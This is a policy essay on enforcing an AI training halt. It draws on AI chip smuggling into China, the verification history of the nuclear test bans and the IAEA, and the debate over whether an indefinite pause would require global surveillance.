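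In December 2025 the United States approved sales of the more powerful H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. That month prosecutors announced a case against smugglers of the same chip. A year later, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

The latest tightening came on 16 November 2026. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centres outside the United States also need one to rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, a practice that had generally been legal. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions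 of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is roughly 760 H100s, which would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, thought Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It wanted enforcement strong enough to keep the number to tens or hundreds. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a congressional committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. But by mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales worth more than $100 million.

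The trade soon exceeded the forecast. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 (median, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

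Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about 25% of smuggling has been detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. This method gives a median of about 530,000.

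The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving more weight to the first.

The table compares its estimates with earlier ones, in H100-equivalents with 90% intervals.

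| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are accurate, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of its method. Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, though customs statistics often disagree for other reasons.

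The largest prosecutions account for much of the first estimate. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI thinks at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

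In an earlier and much smaller case, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, three years after the controls began. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth had reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the prosecutor described it as the first conviction for diverting AI chips.

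Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how uncertain counts of smuggled chips can be. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 among the allegations, but allows that none of them may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Even small smuggling cases matter for a halt. By Epoch AI's count, 1,776 chips reached China in the Texas case. If they were all H100s in one place, they could do 10^24 FLOP of training in about 16 days and 10^25 in a little over five months, but they would need more than 40 years to reach 10^27. Enforcement that let through a few thousand chips could therefore still protect a high cap on training compute, but not a low one.

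### What buyers pay

Trading these chips is legal inside China, so reporters can ask sellers for prices. The table gives quotes for servers with eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, B200s in the first row and B300s in the others.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $420,000–490,000 | about $280,000–330,000 | 1.5 |
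| Late 2025 | about $590,000 | about $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2 to 2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | about $3 million | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5 to 6 |

The 2025 prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* and from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which also gives the April figures. The June price comes from the Financial Times, as cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. For November, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) repeats figures from the South China Morning Post, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* repeats figures from the Washington Post. These two reports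 give similar Chinese prices but different American ones, which explains the wide range in the last row.

The low premium in 2025 suggests that smuggling was cheap and fairly safe. Prices rose sharply after the Super Micro arrests in March 2026, and traders told Reuters that the crackdown had dried up supply. But demand was growing too. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. Nobody can say how much of the price increase came from enforcement and how much from rising demand.

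By late 2026, the controls were making advanced chips hard to get. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been unavailable to buy or rent through his channels. For the $3 million price of one server, a buyer could in principle rent eight B300s in the United States for about six years, which is probably longer than the chips will be useful. Smaller hardware has also become expensive. Thubron reports that the price of a workstation card popular with AI start-ups rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000.

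### Why firms and smugglers take the risk

A ban raises the price of what still gets through, and that price rewards the people who evade it. Suppose a smuggler buys a server at the American price and loses it if the authorities seize it. Leaving out all other costs, the smuggler breaks even when

chance of seizure = 1 − (American price ÷ Chinese price)

At the late 2025 multiple of 1.2, a 17% chance of seizure would have made the trade unprofitable. At the April 2026 multiple of 1.8, it would have taken 45%, and at multiples of 2.5 to 6 it would take 60% to 83%. The real thresholds are lower, since smugglers also have to pay middlemen and may go to prison. But successful enforcement makes the next delivery more profitable, so governments have to keep improving it to have the same effect. Enforcement still helps, because fewer buyers can afford a server at $3 million.

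Smuggling networks also become harder to stop as they gain experience. Allen described their methods as increasingly sophisticated, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly grew over time and moved to newer chips as soon as they came out. Investigators also learn more over time, and Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments, though by then the chips are gone.

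Legitimate companies may have little reason to look closely at a good customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that one in 20 dollars Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. Super Micro denies knowing about the scheme, and Nvidia says strict compliance is a top priority. Companies can also lobby to change the rules. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025 against a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips.

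The longer a restriction lasts, the larger the share of relevant chips that are second-hand. Freedom Bunker quotes a Goldman Sachs specialist as saying that an unusually large number of used B300 systems came up for sale after the November rule, as data centres in South-East Asia tried to reduce their exposure. A manufacturer's sales records show only the first owner of these machines. Some customers of Chinese sellers come from Russia and Iran, so the same market now also helps buyers evade controls on those countries.

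A long restriction also encourages the target to make its own chips. Chinese technology companies are moving much of their chip spending for 2027 to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, though the price of a B300 shows that many buyers still prefer Nvidia.

### How monitoring spread

The first controls mostly required exporters to know what they were selling and whether it was going to China. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres abroad must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that these data centres need a licence by mid-February 2027 if they rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if they file monthly reports.

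After the rule came out, Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials check companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore were using their chips. American officials had already inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025, but the United States did not blacklist the company until November 2026, so an inspection doesn't necessarily settle what happened to the missing chips.

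The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced chips. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users. A House committee passed the bill in March 2026. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

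Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its chips are. The software would help most with newly sold chips and do little about chips that smugglers already have. An inspector who knew a chip's location would still not know whether it was training a model.

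The Senate has also passed a bill to pay people who report smuggling. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes going further by certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies and digital delivery records.

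### Whether time explains the growth

Monitoring has become more intrusive over these four years. The rules now affect more countries, and officials want to know who rents a chip as well as who buys it. Each expansion closed a route that Chinese companies had been using, which is how one would expect enforcement to become more demanding over time.

But the growth was far from steady. The government abandoned the Diffusion Rule, restricted the H20 for only three months and approved the H200. It added nobody to the blacklist for over a year before blacklisting Megaspeed and six related companies in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That gap came in the middle of a smuggling boom, which suggests that time alone does not drive enforcement.

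Politics explains much of the timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling and a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed. The rule also came just before a summit with China, and President Trump often threatens new technology restrictions before such summits. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) attributes the momentum behind the three chip bills to the scandal and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

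The chips also became far more valuable over the same period, so the government had more reason to enforce the rules. And the first rules had gaps, such as letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A treaty could cover rented chips from the first day. Its monitoring would then be more intrusive at the beginning, but the intrusiveness might increase less afterwards.

The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that longer restrictions need wider monitoring, but gives much less support to the claim that the monitoring must eventually reach everybody. The new duties fall on chipmakers, shippers and data centres, and none of the measures involves searching homes or questioning scientists. The duties can still be heavy for those companies. An adviser quoted by CNA expects new projects in South-East Asia to face delays of months, and NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast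 Asian countries* reports that shares in two Malaysian data centre builders fell by nearly 20% the next day.

Better technology might also replace some of the paperwork. CNAS (2024) warned that the controls were hard to enforce and could become too burdensome for exporters and users, and proposed building security features into the chips instead. More chips would then be monitored, but their owners might have fewer forms to fill in and fewer visits from officials.

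### What works against a black market

Smuggled chips matter less over time as the world produces more and better ones. Global sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China would have fallen from about 3% of the world's stock to little more than 1% a year later. A halt that stopped chip production would remove this advantage for enforcers, because newer chips would no longer be outclassing the smuggled ones. The smuggled chips would still wear out, but more efficient training could make each one more dangerous in the meantime. Freedom Bunker reports that the A100, which is over five years old, is still among the best options left for some Chinese buyers.

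Nvidia also provides no support for diverted systems, and Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that the company argues they are often short-lived as a result. That would be a serious problem for a large training run, which needs thousands of machines to work together for months. However, the number of chips on sale suggests that buyers have found other people to maintain them, and few would pay $3 million for a server they expected to fail quickly.

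A halt would reduce private demand for smuggled chips in a way export controls do not. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips today can openly train a model, release it and earn money from it. A congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If training the model were illegal everywhere, its developer would have to hide the product as well as the hardware, and few investors would fund that.

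But much of the demand would survive if inference stayed legal. Chinese companies want B300s partly to serve their existing models to customers. If a halt restricted chip supply, some of these companies might buy smuggled chips for inference, and someone could later use them for training. The hardwired pause would reduce this problem by supplying inference-only chips, but a shortage during the changeover could create the same kind of premium as in China.

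### Where the comparison breaks down

China has no duty to enforce American export controls, so sellers can advertise openly and American investigators cannot search the buyers' data centres. If China had joined a halt, its police could start by investigating the sellers whom journalists found by asking around. Most of the 660,000 H100-equivalents are missing only from the United States' point of view, and a cooperative Chinese government could probably find many of them. A government that intended to cheat could also find them and collect them for its own use.

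The controls also leave buyers legal alternatives, which probably reduces smuggling. During the three-month ban on the H20 in 2025, smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of chips into China, according to the Financial Times, and the market slowed when the United States said it would allow sales again. A worldwide ban on selling AI chips would remove the legal alternatives, but it would also remove the countries where smugglers can now buy chips legally. Smugglers would then have to rely on theft, secret production and the existing stock.

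Prices would also deter a state less than they would a company. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If the same is true of the B300, a $3 million B300 server equals about 20 H100s in computing power. The 3,200 H100-equivalents needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would then cost about $480 million, which many governments could afford. Reaching 10^27 in the same time would take 320,000 and cost about $48 billion, even if such a large order did not push up the price. Those 320,000 H100-equivalents are two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025.

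## What nuclear test bans show about scope, inspection and permanent institutions

Nuclear test bans are better evidence than the American export controls of how much inspection rival states will accept from each other, because China never agreed to those controls. Between 1958 and 1996, governments tried a temporary halt without inspectors, a permanent ban on the tests they could detect from abroad, and a ban on all nuclear explosions backed by a worldwide monitoring network. How much they banned depended largely on how much inspection they would accept.

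### The moratorium of 1958

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed early on about how long a halt to nuclear testing should last. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American participant recalls that in 1957 the Soviets were pushing for a permanent ban on tests in the atmosphere and refused an American suggestion to stop for a year and then see how things went.

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. That summer, scientists met in Geneva to study how to detect explosions from air samples, sound, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. In August, President Eisenhower announced that American tests would stop on 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a treaty, TIME reported.

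The halt in nuclear testing lasted almost three years without a treaty, inspectors or a shared organisation. Each government relied on its own instruments and the other's promise not to test. Then, on 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 57 tests, the largest about 50 megatons.

A series that big takes months to prepare, so much of the preparation must have happened during the moratorium. Instruments for detecting explosions could not detect that preparation. Finke's worry that AI developers would spend a halt preparing to sprint therefore has a precedent. But inspectors might not have saved the moratorium, since the Soviet Union ended it openly. A treaty that required notice of withdrawal might at least have given the United States some warning.

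### Three inspections or seven

The test ban talks stalled over underground tests, because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes and the only way to be sure was to inspect the site. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported the American government's view that other countries could detect tests in the air and the sea from outside Soviet borders, but that the Soviets could hide underground tests below five kilotons. It added that better seismology seemed to be weakening the case for inspections.

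The Soviets saw inspection as espionage, and they had more to lose from it. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, describes an earlier example from 1955, when Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange plans of their military bases and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviets already knew where most American bases were, while the Americans knew much less about Soviet bases, so equal inspection would have revealed far more about the Soviet Union. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the offer the same day.

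Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister that either country could hide 500 atomic bombs from inspectors, but that neither could hide airfields or missile factories. Similarly, AI inspectors would find small clusters harder to detect than enormous data centres.

The two sides spent years bargaining over the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 a year and the Soviets offered three, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted inspections again, but no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. President Kennedy replied that the United States had already lowered its number from 12–20 to 8–10 and had hoped the Soviet Union would make a similar move. By February 1963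 the Americans were asking for seven.

Suppose instruments recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, they would have a 14% chance of investigating at least one of the tests with three visits and a 31% chance with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither quota would make detection certain.

The inspection numbers were therefore political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, as War on the Rocks, a national security publication, pointed out in an August 2026 article on verifying AI agreements. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In April 1963, the British and American ambassadors reportedly offered a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or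 slightly more than four a year, but it did not break the deadlock (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

### A treaty that left out underground tests

Negotiators removed the need for on-site inspections by narrowing the ban, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The treaty had no end date, yet it created no inspectorate or permanent organisation. Each government used its own instruments to check on the others.

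The drawback was that both superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons for decades. If an AI treaty banned only what satellites could detect, developers might similarly move their work to smaller sites or into research on better methods.

Compliance with the narrower ban was not always clear either. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive gas and particles across international borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments avoided publicly criticising each other over these possible breaches. Both apparently preferred an imperfectly observed treaty to a public dispute that might end it.

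In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly nine times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure large tests on site. To enforce a size limit, monitors have to estimate an explosion's yield as well as detect it. A compute cap creates the same difficulty, since inspectors who find a training run still have to work out how large it is.

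### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, covers every nuclear explosion. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, has spent almost 30 years building a network to detect violations. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations had been certified by the end of 2025.

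The plan for the CTBTO's monitoring network includes 170 seismic stations to record tremors, 60 to pick up very low sounds in the air, 11 to listen in the oceans and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. Floyd (2026), who heads the CTBTO, says in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. That is a tenth of the size that American officials thought the Soviets could hide in 1963. Floyd also says the network detected every test North Korea declared.

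Running the network is a permanent job. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 325 staff, about two-thirds of them working on verification. Its 2025 budget was $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support that year, and the organisation warns that it cannot keep using equipment past its useful life. Governments have frozen the budget for 2026, and only 104 of them had paid their 2025 contributions in full by the end of 2025.

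The network can locate a suspicious event, but inspectors may have to visit to find out whether it was nuclear. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, any member could ask for an inspection, using data from the network or from its own lawful monitoring. The rules would then work as follows:

1. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain the event after the organisation asks about it.
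2. The Executive Council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must approve.
3. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
4. They report within 25 days of the council's approval. The inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it.

The treaty's protocol, published by the CTBTO, limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres. No more than 40 inspectors can be present at a time, except during drilling, and none may come from the accusing or accused state. They have 60 days, which the council can extend by up to 70.

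The treaty sets no yearly quota of inspections, which avoids the old argument over whether to allow three or seven a year. The council judges each request and can penalise a state that makes an abusive one. No single country can veto an inspection, whereas the AI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China block one.

The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods and may collect only the information they need. Drilling requires a separate vote of the council. The host can restrict access to protect national security, but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

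None of these inspection powers is available yet, because the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

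States have mostly stopped testing nuclear weapons. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and have tested on only ten occasions since, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may be only part of the reason, since the United States and Russia had stopped before it opened for signature and had learned a great deal from their earlier tests.

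The restraint also looks less secure. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of testing and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that Russia and China deny the accusations. An inspection could help settle such a dispute, but these states have not brought the inspection rules into force.

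### What the wider and permanent ban added

The table compares the three main bans.

| Ban | Tests covered | Duration | Monitoring | On-site inspection | New organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958 | All | Until one side resumed | By each government | None | None |
| Partial ban of 1963 | All except underground | Unlimited | By each government | None | None |
| Comprehensive ban of 1996 | All | Unlimited | By each government and a network of 321 planned stations | On request, once the treaty is in force | CTBTO, with 325 staff |

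Neither the moratorium, which was broad but temporary, nor the 1963 treaty, which was permanent but narrow, had inspectors. Only the 1996 ban, which was both broad and permanent, led governments to build a monitoring organisation. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and the end of the Cold War had made cooperation easier by 1996. Still, they count against the idea that every permanent agreement needs a permanent international body. A government can check a permanent ban with its own instruments if they can detect the forbidden activity from abroad.

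The test bans also became easier to monitor over time because seismology improved, while a bomb of a given size still shook the ground as much as before. Training an AI model of a given capability, however, takes less and less computing power as methods improve, so the monitors of an AI halt would need steadily better tools to detect the same danger.

### How the nuclear inspectors gained new powers

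The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows what can happen when a permanent inspectorate misses something. Its inspections, called safeguards, check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared.

Iraq had accepted these inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that the IAEA had been inspecting regularly. The agency had correctly counted the material Iraq declared but had missed the secret work.

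The failure in Iraq led the IAEA's board to approve a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. States that adopt it must report more of their nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of secret work.

Each state has to accept the protocol before these powers apply to it. At the end of 2024, 31 states had full safeguards agreements but no protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline (2025). The IAEA could conclude only that these states' declared material was still in peaceful use. Three other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not brought the required safeguards agreements into force, so the agency could draw no conclusion about them.

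The work also keeps growing because the world has more nuclear material and facilities to check. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out over 3,000 inspections and other field checks at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is an average of a little over two checks per site. At the same rate, an AI inspectorate supervising 10,000 sites would need about 23,000 checks a year, unless remote monitoring replaced some of them.

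An AI monitoring body would probably gain wider powers, as the IAEA did, if it discovered a secret data centre. Governments would want to know why the inspectors had missed it, and the easiest answer might be to let them search more places. A body that lasts for decades has more chances to fail and gain powers in this way than one that lasts for a year. But the IAEA's wider powers still concern nuclear work and have not become a general right to search homes or read private messages.

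Even inspectors with wide legal powers depend on access to sites. The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a state diverts enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, it could not check the country's stock on schedule, and by 30 July it was telling Iran that the check was overdue, according to an IAEA report (2025). The agency had existed for 68 years and had a clear legal right to inspect, but it still had to negotiate with Iran over how its inspectors would get in.

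### When better monitoring exposes more secrets

The War on the Rocks article argues that technical progress may not solve this conflict between assurance and secrecy. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size. A joint organisation would collect tamper-evident records of chip use, compare them with inventories, and request access to a site if the evidence looked suspicious.

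To check whether a run was below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a company had, how it connected them and how heavily it used them. The same information could reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, or which data centres supported its armed forces. Inspectors would learn this even if everybody obeyed the agreement.

AI systems could help monitors spot a forbidden run in a mass of records, but the same analysis could expose a laboratory's research schedule. Even a short report that a company had complied could reveal more than intended when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. If governments responded by sharing less data, compliance would be harder to confirm, and critics of the agreement could demand tighter checks, which could again disclose confidential work.

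The length of the agreement also matters because a rival can store today's records and analyse them years later with better AI. The monitoring would become more revealing over time even if inspectors never asked for anything new. Deleting old records would reduce this risk but make it harder to investigate violations discovered later.

A War on the Rocks article proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collect, keep and share. The cryptographic methods that Harack and colleagues describe have the same purpose. Whether they would work against a determined state is still conjecture, according to the article.

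This is a serious objection to the hope that better technology will make monitoring steadily less intrusive, though the article supports it with argument rather than measurements. It applies most strongly when permitted and forbidden work share the same machines. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about biology. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks inside may learn a company's secrets. Missile silos are easier to monitor because they have few other uses. A halt would also be easier to monitor if it kept forbidden work and legitimate secrets in separate places.

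### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The largest difference is that a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, sends no signal across borders. North Korea never signed the test ban, yet stations in other countries detected its tests. No similar network could detect a training run in a country that refused to let inspectors in. Intelligence agencies might find a large data centre there, but they would have to infer what its chips were doing.

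Detection may also come too late. The test-ban network detects a nuclear test only after it has happened, but a state usually needs more than one successful test to build an arsenal, so other states still have time to react. An AI training run lasts for months, which gives inspectors longer to find it, but if nobody notices until it ends, the developer already has the model and can copy it.

Few firms make advanced chips, so governments can track or restrict the chips before anybody breaks the rules. The test-ban network lacks this advantage, which makes the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material a closer comparison than listening for explosions. But thousands of businesses own chips and want to use them every day, whereas no commercial service relied on nuclear tests. The chip trade leaves sales records that inspectors can use, but it also means that many more people would object to being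 inspected.

The strategic bargain in an AI halt may also differ from that in a test ban. The nuclear powers could stop testing and keep their weapons, so each still had a deterrent if another cheated. War on the Rocks notes that some arms control agreements rest partly on accepting mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become permanent, a government that stopped would have no comparable protection against cheating, and it would probably want stronger proof of compliance than the nuclear powers ever obtained from one another.

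## Whether an indefinite halt would need worldwide surveillance

Governments have kept the partial nuclear test ban for more than 60 years without searching people's homes. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) doubts that an AI halt could last that long with so little intrusion. In his September 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he concludes that sustaining one for more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state".

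He admits this conclusion is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate. He leaves open whether a brief pause would be worthwhile and doesn't accuse campaigners of wanting a police state. If an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would consider a police state the lesser evil, but in 2023 he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was weak.

### From cheap training to a police state

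The argument has four steps:

1. A country that broke the halt could become immensely rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.
2. Better chips and methods would keep making training cheaper, until people all over the world could afford to train advanced AI.
3. Governments could stop methods from improving only by policing research, much of which consists of small experiments and published ideas.
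4. Enforcement would have to outweigh the temptation to cheat everywhere, which would probably take a world government with very intrusive powers.

Matthew Barnett thinks the need for worldwide surveillance counts against campaigning for an indefinite halt, whether or not governments would impose it. The halt would fail if they didn't. If they did, they might have to fight the countries that refused to join, and the distrust created by a police state could outlast the police state itself. He points out that decades after reunification, East Germans vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans.

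*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) quotes Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, as saying that the global government needed to enforce a ban "would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". According to Astral Codex Ten, she also expected most treaties of this kind to fail. David Manheim, who favoured regulation, answered that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has led to global tyranny so far. His account of past treaties is fair, but none of them had to stop people from doing something on an ordinary computer.

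### What Bostrom's essay supports

Matthew Barnett takes his picture of the police state from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In Bostrom's example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not get rid of these materials, and perhaps more than one person in a million would use the bomb whatever the punishment. States would therefore have to watch everybody closely enough to intervene while an attacker was still preparing.

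Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. A halt that left today's AI models in use would probably leave governments with much of the technology for such monitoring.

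Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and he gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. He warns that a harmful ideology could capture a world government and prevent anyone from trying an alternative.

Universal surveillance is central to his argument only where individuals or small groups could cause the destruction. He gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible example of a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to take risks that endanger everyone. He is unsure that watching citizens would help with that problem, and thinks it could even make conflict between states worse. Instead, he proposes a way for states to restrain one another.

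Frontier AI currently fits the second description, because only a few companies and states can afford the largest training runs. It would start to resemble the homemade bomb only if a dangerous model became cheap enough for almost anyone to train. Even then, the threat of prison could deter many people tempted to train one, because most would want to make money rather than destroy the world, though those who went ahead might be just as dangerous through carelessness as through malice.

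### How much a defector would gain

Matthew Barnett compares tax havens with countries that would break the halt. Governments have repeatedly tried to eliminate these havens, but some countries keep taxes low because it attracts capital. He expects AI to be far more tempting.

Tax havens show that states will defy an international consensus for money. But a country can become a tax haven just by changing its laws, whereas training advanced AI takes chips, which other states could refuse to sell. Other states also have little reason to fear a tax haven, but they might threaten sanctions or force against a country if they thought its AI could kill them.

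The prize also depends on keeping control of the AI, so a government that expected to lose control would see nothing to gain from being first. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, also questions the size of the prize. He argues that without measures such as competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI might produce no growth take-off, along with far more inequality than anyone has yet experienced.

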